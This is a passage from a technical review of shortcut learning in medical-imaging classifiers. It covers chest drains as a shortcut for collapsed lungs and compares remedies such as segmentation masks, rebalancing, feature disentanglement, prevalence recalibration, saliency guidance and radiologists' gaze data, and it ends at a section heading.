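In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that Zech had trained on the NIH images to reproduce Stanford's CheXNet. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through its errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. She then checked every collapsed lung in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

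The overall AUROC of 0.87 does not show this difference. It is also a little lower than the roughly 0.91 that the two group scores imply if both groups had the same comparison images. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, which is small compared with the gap between the groups.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the neglected group automatically. They used the network's internal features to group similar collapsed-lung images into clusters. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the images had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. A developer who looked at the two clusters might well have spotted the drains. However, the same method did not clearly separate the important groups in a collection of bone X-rays.

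Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, reproduced the effect with networks trained on CheXpert, the Stanford collection. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled the drains, which suggests that labelling this shortcut does not require a radiologist. The team tested the networks on 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 300 without, and varied how many of the collapsed lungs had a drain. These are the AUROCs for the smallest and largest training sets:

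| Collapsed lungs in the test | CheXpert, 4,000 training images | CheXpert, 24,000 training images | NIH, 4,000 training images | NIH, 24,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.753 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.743 | 0.810 | 0.677 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.698 | 0.767 | 0.582 | 0.655 |

Six times as much training data improved every score but hardly narrowed the gap between drained and undrained cases. Drained cases also still scored higher in the external test on NIH images. The model trained on the most data scored higher on drained patients from that outside hospital (0.811) than on undrained patients from the training hospital (0.767).

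These results could also arise because doctors tend to drain the more serious collapses, which may be easier to see. None of the 300 comparison images had a drain, so the test could not show whether the network would mistake a drain for a collapse.

Rueckel and colleagues included the missing control cases, 293 images with a drain but no collapse, in their test set of 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. On the misaligned cases, which were undrained collapses and drained patients without a collapse, one of their prototypes could not tell the two apart at all, even when the collapse was large. Its AUROC reached 0.856 on the aligned cases. The failure on large collapses is hard to explain by a difference in severity. The problem persists, as *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* still lists chest tubes among the common sources of false alarms.

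### Marking where the disease is

An expert can help by marking the collapse, without mentioning the drain. Rueckel and colleagues trained their final prototype with outlines of the collapsed area in all the positive images, compared with 47% for the earlier prototype. The AUROC rose from 0.601 to 0.831 for undrained collapses and from 0.767 to 0.892 for drained ones, so the gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. The gap remained clearest for collapses less than a centimetre wide, many of which were too small to outline for training.

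The outlines may not explain all of the improvement. The final prototype was also trained on images from additional hospitals, including a few from the hospital that supplied the test images, and it no longer used positive labels that software had extracted from written reports.

In *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) compared training labels that locate the disease more or less precisely. An ordinary label indicates only that the image shows a collapsed lung. A bounding box marks a rectangle around the collapse, and a segmentation mask marks its exact pixels. Training with boxes or masks changes the network's task to predicting which pixels belong to the disease, whereas an explanation penalty leaves the task unchanged.

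The team illustrated the effect with artificial images of 1,600 pixels, in which the disease was a faint square of 64 pixels and the shortcut a much more conspicuous square of 144. An ordinary label marks the whole image as positive, including the shortcut. A mask labels the shortcut's pixels as negative, so a network that flags them increases its loss. Saab and colleagues proved that as the label becomes more precise, the shortcut eventually carries no information about the disease within the area labelled positive. The proof assumes that the shortcut and the disease do not overlap.

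They then tested the idea on SIIM-ACR, a public set of 12,047 chest X-rays with expert masks, and on skin images with seven shortcuts whose link to melanoma reversed in the test set. These are the AUROCs:

| Training labels | Chest X-rays, all cases | Chest X-rays, misaligned cases | Skin images, shortcuts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0.359 |
| Boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 | 0.305 |
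| Masks | 0.933 | 0.820 | 0.727 |

On chest X-rays, more precise labels greatly improved results on misaligned cases without worsening results on the test set as a whole. The comparison with ordinary labels is not quite fair, because the networks trained on boxes and masks had a different design and used artificially varied versions of the images. But the design alone cannot account for the gain, because on skin images the network trained on boxes had the same design as the one trained on masks and still did worse than the network trained on ordinary labels.

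The boxes probably failed there because they covered about 50% more of the image than the masks and included more of the rulers, ink and other artefacts. Even the masks included hair, because it always overlapped the lesion. A drain overlaps the disease much less, though its tip may lie inside the collapsed area. Its position can still help a network predict where the collapse is.

Masks take longer to draw than boxes. Saab and colleagues estimated the extra cost for 10,000 positive images at $280 for boxes and $12,200 for masks, assuming one second per click, 45 clicks per mask and a clinician paid $100 an hour. With only 600 training images, boxes and masks gave almost the same AUROC on misaligned cases (0.654 and 0.656), so the extra precision of masks helped only with more data. Training methods that make better use of a few masks raised the AUROC to as much as 0.697, but they gave no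 benefit with 2,200 images. Other researchers have tried recording radiologists' eye movements for the same disease, which would avoid the need for drawing.

### Labelling the drain instead

If the training data includes a record of which patients have a drain, developers can rebalance it. Suppose 75% of patients with a collapse have a drain and 75% of the others do not. Counting every undrained patient with a collapse and every drained patient without one three times means that half the patients in each category have a drain, so the drain no longer predicts the label. A related method, group distributionally robust optimisation, divides patients into groups by collapse and drain, and gives more weight during training to whichever group has the highest loss.

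Other methods avoid the need for a drain label on every training image, which *Beyond Metadata* (2026) identifies as a limit of group-based training. "Just train twice" (JTT) trains one network, finds the images it gets wrong, and gives those images more weight when training a second network. GEORGE groups images by clustering the first network's internal features. In the SIIM-ACR experiment by Saab and colleagues, JTT reached an AUROC of 0.559 on misaligned cases and GEORGE reached 0.634. Both improved on ordinary training, but boxes and masks did better. The first network's errors and clusters only roughly indicate which patients have drains.

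Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, which combines the network's features into a score. It uses a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This can work only if the earlier layers have already learned to detect the disease.

Another option is to train the network to report drains as a separate finding. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial network on 2,557 X-ray studies. Its AUROC was 0.981 for ordinary collapses, and it did not do meaningfully worse in any subgroup, including those defined by the presence of a drain. Saab and colleagues describe related work by Seah in which a network learned 127 findings, five of them types of chest tube. These results are encouraging, but training a network to report tubes does not stop it from also using them to predict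 a collapse. The 2021 study did not compare the commercial network with a version trained without the extra labels, so better data may explain its success equally well.

### Separating the shortcut from the disease

Developers can also use shortcut labels to separate the network's internal features, a technique called feature disentanglement. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several versions of it with simple rebalancing, though not for drains. The two tasks were detecting fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the shortcut, and detecting drusen, small deposits under the retina, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut.

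Their networks reduced each image to four numbers. Two of these, z₁, had to predict the disease, and the other two, z₂, had to predict the shortcut. Most versions used this loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

D measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. One version measured dependence with distance correlation, which is zero only when z₁ and z₂ are independent. Another used mutual information, which is also zero only when they are independent but requires a second network to estimate. An adversarial version used a single set of features and trained the network to make the shortcut unpredictable from them.

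In training, 95% of the images were aligned. The table gives the AUROCs on test sets in which 95% were misaligned:

| Training | Fluid around the lungs | Drusen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing alone | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 |
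| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 0.82 |

For fluid around the lungs, rebalancing alone did as well as the best of the more complicated methods, since the 0.01 difference between them is much smaller than the variation between training runs. In a third test on handwritten digits, it also came within 0.01 of the best result. On the retinal scans, adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98 and made the results much more consistent. The combination took 10 minutes to train, compared with 6 for rebalancing alone and 76 for mutual information, so it is a reasonable next step when rebalancing is not enough.

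The weak results for maximum mean discrepancy are not surprising. It measures whether z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, which they would if one were an exact copy of the other. A low value therefore does not mean they are independent.

Information about a shortcut can remain in a network's features without having much effect on its predictions. In the handwritten-digit dataset, where the shortcut was the digit's thickness, a simple classifier could still recover thickness from z₁ with 84% accuracy after rebalancing, yet the network's AUROC on the reversed test was 0.97.

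### Recalibrating the scores

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) leaves the network's features unchanged and corrects its scores afterwards. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the disease occurs, so that 80% of images scored 0.8 show a collapsed lung. Ordinary training tends to calibrate scores separately for any group that the network can recognise. If 75% of the patients with chest drains in the training data have a collapsed lung, their scores will average about 0.75. Scores for patients with drains will then be too high at a hospital where a smaller share of them have a collapsed lung.

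Let r be the original score, π_g the disease rate in the patient's group and π* a common rate that the developer chooses. The corrected score is:

r′ = (π*/π_g) · r / [ (π*/π_g) · r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) · (1 − r) ]

Suppose the disease rate is 75% with a drain and 25% without, and the common rate is 50%. A drained patient with a score of 0.9 gets:

(0.5/0.75 × 0.9) / (0.5/0.75 × 0.9 + 0.5/0.25 × 0.1) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

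An undrained patient with a score of 0.4 gets:

(0.5/0.25 × 0.4) / (0.5/0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5/0.75 × 0.6) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67

The calculation is simpler in odds. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and a drain alone gives odds of 3 to 1. Dividing the first by the second leaves odds of 3 to 1 from the rest of the image, which is a score of 0.75. The correction can also reverse the order of two patients. A drained patient with a score of 0.7 drops to 0.44, below the corrected score of the undrained patient who started at 0.4.

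In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group on validation images, weighted so that patients with and without a collapse counted equally. They trained networks on data in which 75% of the collapsed lungs had a drain and 75% of the other images had none. Two of the networks, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, were foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. The team kept their weights frozen and trained only a small classifier on top. These are the AUROCs with ordinary training, before and after recalibration:

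| Network and data | Aligned, before | Misaligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |
| DenseNet-121, SIIM-ACR | 0.991 | 0.496 | 0.893 | 0.731 |

The network in the first row had learned something about collapsed lungs, although it had seemed to recognise little except drains. Refitting the last layer of a network of the same design gave 0.806 on aligned cases and only 0.452 on misaligned ones. Recalibration seems to have overcorrected the foundation models, because they then scored well above their aligned results on misaligned cases.

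A rough calculation supports the idea that the network used the drain much as a well-calibrated predictor should. If the lungs alone allow an AUROC of 0.73, the strength of this evidence follows a bell curve, and the network adds exactly the right amount to its score for the drain, its AUROC would be about 0.99 on aligned cases and 0.12 on misaligned ones. A very low misaligned score can therefore result from weak evidence in the lungs combined with a strong clue from the drain, and does not prove that the network ignored the disease. This is the structural conflict that D'Amour and colleagues described, in which greater robustness lowers performance at the original hospital, here from 0.995 to 0.73 on aligned cases.

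On SIIM-ACR, recalibration also beat the method of Saab and colleagues, which Kina and Petersen describe as dependent on bounding boxes. It may not beat precise masks, since it reached 0.731 on misaligned cases, compared with 0.82 for masks in the original experiment. The two teams used different training and test images, so neither comparison shows conclusively which method is better.

The test sets were also small, with 100 images each, or 25 for each combination of drain and disease. With so few images, an AUROC of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.87, and repeating the training ten times does not narrow it. Most of the CheXpert drain labels came from another network, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images. The team kept only that network's most confident predictions, which probably favoured drains that were easy to see and made the shortcut stronger than it would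 be in an ordinary archive.

Recalibration also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. A hospital could record this or use a drain detector, but errors would lead to the wrong correction. Methods that change the training, such as masks and rebalancing, do not need this information for new patients.

Recalibration raises or lowers the scores of a whole group but keeps their order within it, so it cannot make the network better at telling undrained patients with a collapsed lung from those without one. That requires better evidence from the lungs themselves, which marking the disease may help a network learn. Recalibration can stop a single alarm threshold from missing too many collapsed lungs in undrained patients, but a separate threshold for those patients would do the same.

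## Chest X-rays with regions marked by radiologists

The outlines of collapsed lungs helped because networks trained on them had to find the disease itself. Many researchers have tried to get a similar benefit from ordinary diagnostic networks by pushing their saliency into regions that radiologists have marked. They assume that a network whose saliency map matches a radiologist's marks relies on the disease, and so will do better when a shortcut fails. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues started from this assumption and tested it in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). Their final version, from 2021, reports that the assumption held for artificial images but not for X-rays.

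### Five ways to use a mask

Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with five methods, all of which need a mask during training but not afterwards.

The simplest method trains the network on masked images. The team left the marked region unchanged and shuffled the pixels outside it, in a new random order each time. This destroys the shapes of shoulders, side markers and other objects in the background but preserves the background's overall brightness. The network receives complete images in the test.

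Activation matching, which the team introduced under the name ActDiff, uses both versions of each image:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · ‖ h(masked image) − h(full image) ‖

h stands for the network's internal features near its last layer, and the vertical bars mean the distance between the two sets of features. The distance is large if the background strongly affects the features. A network could also shrink the distance by producing the same features for every image, but then it could not tell ill patients from healthy ones, and the ordinary loss would rise.

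The adversarial method has the same goal but uses a second network, which learns to tell whether features came from a masked or a full image. The first network learns to prevent this while still giving correct diagnoses. Despite its name, the method does not use the worst-case image changes of ordinary adversarial training.

The last two methods, RRR and GradMask, penalise gradients outside the mask. RRR is the penalty from the skin experiments, while GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the network's raw scores for the two classes. Unlike GradMask's penalty, RRR's fades when the network gives the two classes similar probabilities, as it usually does early in training.

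### Counting crosses

The artificial task was to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. The crosses could appear anywhere. In the 500 training images, a small box always appeared at the bottom left for one cross and at the bottom right for two. In the test images, the box positions were reversed, so a network that relied on the box would have an AUROC of 0.

Ordinary training produced that result. Networks also learned to count the crosses when trained on masked images or with activation matching, and did so less reliably with the adversarial method. The two gradient penalties stopped the networks from relying on the box, but training with them was unstable and never reached the best scores.

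Four of the five methods moved saliency away from the box, as expected, and runs with better saliency tended to have better AUROCs. The fifth, training on masked images, gave good results even though its saliency maps still highlighted the box.

### Linking disease to a hospital or a view

Viviano and colleagues then built two medical tasks with the same kind of reversal. In the first, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from PadChest and the NIH. In the training data, 90% of the ill patients came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH, and the test data had the opposite proportions. Each hospital supplied half the images, and half of all images showed the disease. A network that recognised only the hospital would therefore have an AUROC of 0.90 on data like the training set and 0.10 on the test set.

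For this task, the mask was a circle rather than a region marked by a radiologist. It excluded the edges of the image, where the two hospitals' X-rays visibly differed.

The second task was to detect pneumonia in X-rays where radiologists had drawn boxes around the signs of disease. The shortcut was the view, meaning whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images had one view, and in the test 90% had the other.

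To compare a saliency map with a mask, the team kept as many of the map's highest-rated pixels as the mask contained. They then divided the area that these pixels shared with the mask by the area that either covered. An exact match scores 1. A random map would score about 0.33 if the mask covered half of the image and 0.05 if it covered a tenth. These are the averages from ten runs, using integrated gradients, a saliency method that adds up gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one:

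| Training | Hospital task, AUROC | Hospital task, overlap | View task, AUROC | View task, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Several methods helped when the shortcut reversed, especially on the view task, but they were of little use when the training data had no such shortcut. With no link between disease and hospital, ordinary training scored 0.93 and the best alternative, GradMask, scored 0.94. With no link between disease and view, ordinary training scored 0.76 and every other method did worse.

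The overlap scores did not show which networks had improved. On the view task, activation matching gave the best AUROC and the worst overlap. GradMask gave the best overlap on one of the other two saliency measures (0.17, compared with 0.10 for ordinary training), but its AUROC was no better than guessing. On the hospital task, activation matching and GradMask improved both AUROC and overlap, but training on masked images gave the highest AUROC while making the patient's shoulders more prominent in the saliency maps.

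Viviano and colleagues suggest that one reason for such maps is that a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image. A filter that has learned to detect an edge inside the mask will also respond to edges outside it, and a saliency map shows this response even if it does little to predict the diagnosis. Masked training images also hide the shoulders, so the network's scores may vary arbitrarily with a shoulder's appearance. That would add noise to the diagnosis, but not the systematic errors that a shortcut causes.

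Overlap between saliency and the radiologists' boxes was very low for every method on the view task, so the experiment doesn't show how well a network would generalise if the two really did match. It does show that AUROC can improve from 0.20 to 0.68 with no sign of the improvement in the saliency map, and that a network performing at chance can have a visibly better map.

### How much the masks contributed

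Other results in the appendix make it less clear that the masks caused the gains. When Viviano and colleagues searched a wider range of settings for activation matching on the view task, they chose a λ of about 10⁻¹² and got an AUROC of 0.71. A weight this small should make the penalty negligible, yet the network did far better than the ordinary one. They suspect that even tiny values have a strong effect when the boxes are small. A more likely explanation is some other difference in the set-up, such as the learning rate, which was several hundred times lower than in ordinary training. The finding about saliency still holds, because the maps failed to reflect the improvement, whatever its cause.

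RRR did not get a fair test either. On both tasks with a shortcut, the search selected the weakest penalty allowed, 0.0001, which made RRR almost the same as ordinary training.

The team also chose all these settings using validation images in which the shortcut was already reversed, and a hospital might not have such images. When they repeated the experiment with validation images that had the same shortcut as the training data, they fixed λ at 1, because they could not use these images to tell which value worked. On the hospital task, training on masked images still raised the test AUROC from 0.64 to 0.78, and GradMask raised it to 0.74. On the view task, no method scored above 0.43.

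Ordinary training scored 0.37 on the view task this time, up from 0.20, although the method had not changed. So some of the differences between methods may also come from how the team selected the final version of each network. The team recommends choosing λ with images from a different environment, which doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is.

### Training the saliency map directly

More recent methods have been much better at moving saliency into radiologists' boxes. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, a paper from October, trained networks to detect 14 abnormalities in 15,000 chest X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset. One X-ray can show several abnormalities, so the method makes a separate Grad-CAM map for each and compares it only with the boxes for that abnormality. The penalty for one map is:

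penalty = 1 − (saliency inside the boxes / all saliency)

Only parts of the saliency map with at least half of its maximum value count toward the penalty. If those values add up to 8 and 2 of that lies inside the boxes, the penalty is 0.75, the share that lies outside. The saliency does not have to fill the box, because a rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue. Faruqui and Dubey average the penalties for each abnormality and then across abnormalities, so that common findings do not dominate. A weight α sets the strength of the penalty.

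The table compares ordinary training with the strongest penalty, α = 1, for four network designs. The F1 score combines the share of abnormalities that the network found with the share of its positive findings that were correct. Mean average precision measures how well it ranked images with each abnormality above the others:

| Network | Share of saliency inside boxes | F1 score | Mean average precision |
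|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 | 0.539 → 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 | 0.621 → 0.666 |

The saliency moved a lot, mostly with the weakest penalty. At α = 0.1, EfficientNet-B1 already had 0.553 of its saliency inside the boxes. Diagnostic performance changed much less, and one of the four networks got slightly worse. Faruqui and Dubey trained each configuration only once, so the small gains may be no larger than the normal variation between runs. The test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so the results don't show whether the networks would do better at another hospital.

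The improvement in saliency is also less informative than it looks, because the team used Grad-CAM maps both to train the networks and to score them. As in the pneumonia study, each region of a network's late layers can also reflect pixels some distance away. Vision transformers (the ViT and Swin networks) can mix information from distant parts of the image at several stages. A network could therefore satisfy the penalty by carrying information about the scanner into the cells inside the box. Faruqui and Dubey acknowledge that better alignment does not prove the maps show what caused a prediction.

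Networks can even be trained to produce misleading saliency maps. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained networks to place their saliency at the edges of the image, a technique called passive fooling. In most cases the maps did highlight the edges, and earlier work had shown that this can be done without reducing accuracy. If training can move saliency to a meaningless place without changing the diagnoses much, moving it to a sensible place is weak evidence that the network uses different features.

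*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, May 2026), an earlier study by the team that ran the VinDr-CXR experiment, supports the same conclusion. The team trained 224 networks on seven yes-or-no tasks, with different versions of the penalty and four values of α. As α rose, median accuracy stayed about the same, but mean accuracy gradually fell and the results became more variable, so a strong penalty seems to have harmed some networks. A strong penalty also concentrated the saliency as a whole inside the boxes but reduced the share of the highest-rated pixels that fell there, which is odd because the penalty was defined as one minus that share. This study also had no external test.

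### Gains without the masks

Another method allows a direct comparison between expert masks and a rule that needs no expert. Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, trained a vision transformer to detect four conditions. The network produces an attention map for each condition, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the image. Their method, H-EGL, adds two terms to the loss:

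total loss = ordinary loss + α · (mismatch with the expert's mask) + β · (similarity between the maps for different conditions)

The last term needs no masks. It pushes the network to use different regions for different conditions, on the theory that this leads to more distinctive features. Shu and colleagues averaged five runs and tested each version on the same 553 images:

| Training | Test AUROC | Drop from validation to test |
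|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 0.881 | 0.025 |
| Expert masks only | 0.884 | 0.025 |
| Distinct maps only | 0.893 | 0.014 |
| Both (H-EGL) | 0.893 | 0.015 |

The expert masks made almost no difference to the AUROC, alone or in combination. They may have helped at a fixed threshold, since the F1 score was 0.694 with both terms and 0.676 without the masks, but the standard deviations were 0.012 to 0.019. When the team added random noise to the test images, the versions with and without masks again performed almost identically.

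Shu and colleagues call the drop in performance from validation to test a generalisation gap. The validation and test images came from the same public dataset, so the gap mainly reflects overfitting and choosing the version that did best on the validation images, rather than shortcut learning.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka found that the benefit of guiding saliency depends on the task. They started with an existing method that matches the saliency map for the correct class to a person's marks. They then tried three extensions that also used the map for the wrong class, for example by matching the difference between the two maps to the marks. On chest X-rays, the existing method had an AUROC of 0.866 and the extensions scored between 0.855 and 0.857. On computer-generated faces, two extensions raised the AUROC from 0.602 to 0.651.

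The face test included images from generators absent from the training data, while the X-ray test images came from the same source as the training images. This fits Viviano and colleagues' finding that masks help mainly under a distribution shift. However, Piland and colleagues compared ways of guiding saliency but did not include an unguided network, so their results do not show whether guidance helps on X-rays.

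### Better results at other hospitals

The best evidence for marked regions comes from *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which tested its networks on X-rays from elsewhere. Radiologists labeled 34,501 chest X-rays for nine conditions and drew boxes around the signs of each. One network, CheXNet, learned only from the labels, while another, CheXDet, learned to draw the boxes itself and give each one a diagnosis. CheXDet's approach is similar to the one Saab and colleagues tested on collapsed lungs.

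On images from the original source, the two networks performed about equally well when trained on at least 40% of the training data. On images from other sources, CheXDet was much better at detecting some findings. Its AUROC for fractures was 0.78 on PadChest, compared with 0.55 for CheXNet, and 0.67 compared with 0.51 on a set of NIH images. Adding 179,919 X-rays from Stanford to CheXNet's training data raised its PadChest AUROC for fractures only to 0.58, and lowered its AUROC for nodules (small spots in the lung) from 0.66 to 0.55.

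For six conditions, Luo and colleagues also measured how well each network located the disease in NIH images. The location score in this table has a maximum of 1, and each arrow runs from CheXNet to CheXDet:

| Condition | Location score, NIH | Diagnosis AUROC, PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.08 → 0.79 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.04 → 0.55 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.18 → 0.34 | 0.79 → 0.83 |
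| Mass | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.55 → 0.63 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.95 → 0.94 |
| Nodule | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.78 |

Even here, better location did not go with better diagnosis. Location improved most for enlarged hearts, but their diagnosis did not improve. Nodules had the largest gain in diagnosis and no gain in location. The location scores probably exaggerate CheXNet's failures, since the team had to derive CheXNet's boxes from Grad-CAM maps, and a map that highlighted only part of the heart could count as a miss.

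The boxes may have reduced shortcut learning, as Luo and colleagues conclude, but CheXDet also had a newer design and received larger images (768 pixels across, compared with 512). The clearest gains were for fractures, nodules and masses, which are often small, so the extra detail could explain some of the improvement. Isolating the effect of the boxes would require comparing networks trained with and without them, using the same design and image size.

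A related approach penalises whatever the background contributes to the network's score. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* introduced ISNet, which measures this contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that traces the network's output backwards and divides it among the pixels. The experiments included COVID-19 X-rays and geometric shapes planted in the background as shortcuts. In *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) developed versions that train much faster when there are many possible diagnoses. They report that these versions beat several leading models on COVID-19 X-rays from outside the training distribution. These results suggest that removing the background's influence can help when the shortcut is in the background, but they do not show that a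 better relevance map reliably indicates a more robust network.

### Can a saliency map warn of an error?

Even if saliency maps reveal little about a network as a whole, they might help a doctor spot individual mistakes. If a map highlights the patient's shoulder, for example, the doctor might ignore the diagnosis. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this with two networks trained on NIH images. Each network made 303,768 decisions on new images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

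For each decision, they calculated how strongly the saliency was concentrated in the chest:

enrichment = (share of saliency inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If 90% of the saliency falls in a chest that covers 60% of the image, the enrichment is 1.5. Saliency spread evenly over the image gives 1. They then asked how often a correct positive finding had a higher enrichment than a wrong one, and did the same for the network's confidence, measured as the distance of its score from the decision threshold. These are the resulting AUROCs for one of the networks, a DenseNet-121, with Grad-CAM maps:

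| Site | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Enrichment was useless at the first two sites and only moderately useful in Hanoi. For the second network, a vision transformer, it was close to chance at every site. Adding enrichment to a confidence-based error detector never meaningfully improved the detector, and the confidence intervals rule out an AUROC gain of more than 0.011.

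In Hanoi, the addition lowered the AUROC of the DenseNet-121's detector by 0.023. At the NIH, findings with more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence. The detector therefore treated concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi it was a sign that a finding was correct. Chapagai and colleagues think that much of this reversal came from the mix of findings at each site. Refitting the detector with local labels corrected the direction but did not help it find false positives.

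Enrichment is a crude measure, because it can be high even when a map highlights the wrong lung. Comparing the map with the exact location of the disease might work better, but a radiologist would have to mark that location first, and by then the diagnosis would usually be known. The study also had no human readers, so it does not show what radiologists would notice in the maps. For now, confidence is a more useful warning of errors than enrichment. Keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet-121's positive findings in Hanoi reduced the share that were wrong from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3%.

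### Shortcuts that a mask cannot separate

A mask can exclude a shortcut only if the shortcut is in a different place from the disease. This largely explains why masks worked well for chest drains and less predictably for hospitals and views. Changing the direction of the beam alters the whole image. In Viviano and colleagues' averages, the lungs differed between the two views, as did the shoulders and torso, so even a perfect box around the pneumonia would contain some of the shortcut. It would also contain some of a machine's imprint, which Bender and colleagues detected even in small patches of tissue.

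The mask can also create a shortcut. In the view task, only the pneumonia images had boxes, so masking may have made images of ill and healthy patients differ in a way unrelated to their lungs. This could be why training on masked images gave a score of only 0.50 on complete images when disease and view were not linked. A penalty that applies only to images with boxes avoids this problem, but it does not guide the network on healthy images, where the network can rely on a shortcut just as much.

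The most drastic option is to remove everything outside the lungs in both training and testing. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* compared networks trained on complete X-rays with networks given only the lungs. With only the lungs, the best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 to 0.83, but the saliency maps looked much better because they concentrated on the lungs instead of the corners, where printed annotations often appear. The researchers argue that the lower score is more realistic. This is plausible, but they ran tests across different sources only with the lung images, which scored 0.77 and 0.70, so it is unclear whether complete images would have done worse.

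They also trained networks to identify which collection an image came from. Cutting out the lungs made this harder, but the networks still did it fairly well. They may have relied partly on signs of the disease, because most of the COVID-19 images came from one collection and most of the healthy ones from another. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by running the same check on images of healthy patients only.

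## Chest X-rays and mammograms with radiologists' eye movements

Drawing boxes or outlines on thousands of images takes radiologists a long time. An eye tracker below the screen can instead record where they look as they read an X-ray, without interrupting their work. The recordings reveal some of their priorities, because radiologists have to look at the parts that matter. *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such recordings as cheap to collect. However, *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) points out that eye tracking needs special hardware and radiologists who are physically present, so existing datasets have only a few readers from single institutions.

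### From eye movements to a heat map

Eyes move in quick jumps (saccades) and pause in between (fixations). In *Follow My Eye*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) tracked the gaze of two radiologists as they graded arthritis in knee X-rays, recording its position 90 times a second until the radiologist pressed a key to give a diagnosis. The team kept only the stretches where the gaze moved in small steps, which suggests that the radiologist was concentrating rather than searching. They turned each remaining point into a blurred spot and added the spots together to make a heat map, which is brightest where the radiologist looked longest.

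Researchers have used these maps in three main ways:

- They add an explanation penalty for differences between the network's saliency map and the heat map, as Wang, Ouyang and colleagues did.
- They hide the parts of each training image that the radiologist ignored.
- They give the network the gaze data as a second input, which means that somebody must also record gaze for every new patient.

As Viviano and colleagues found, however, a better-looking saliency map need not mean a more robust network.

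### Dropping the patches nobody looked at

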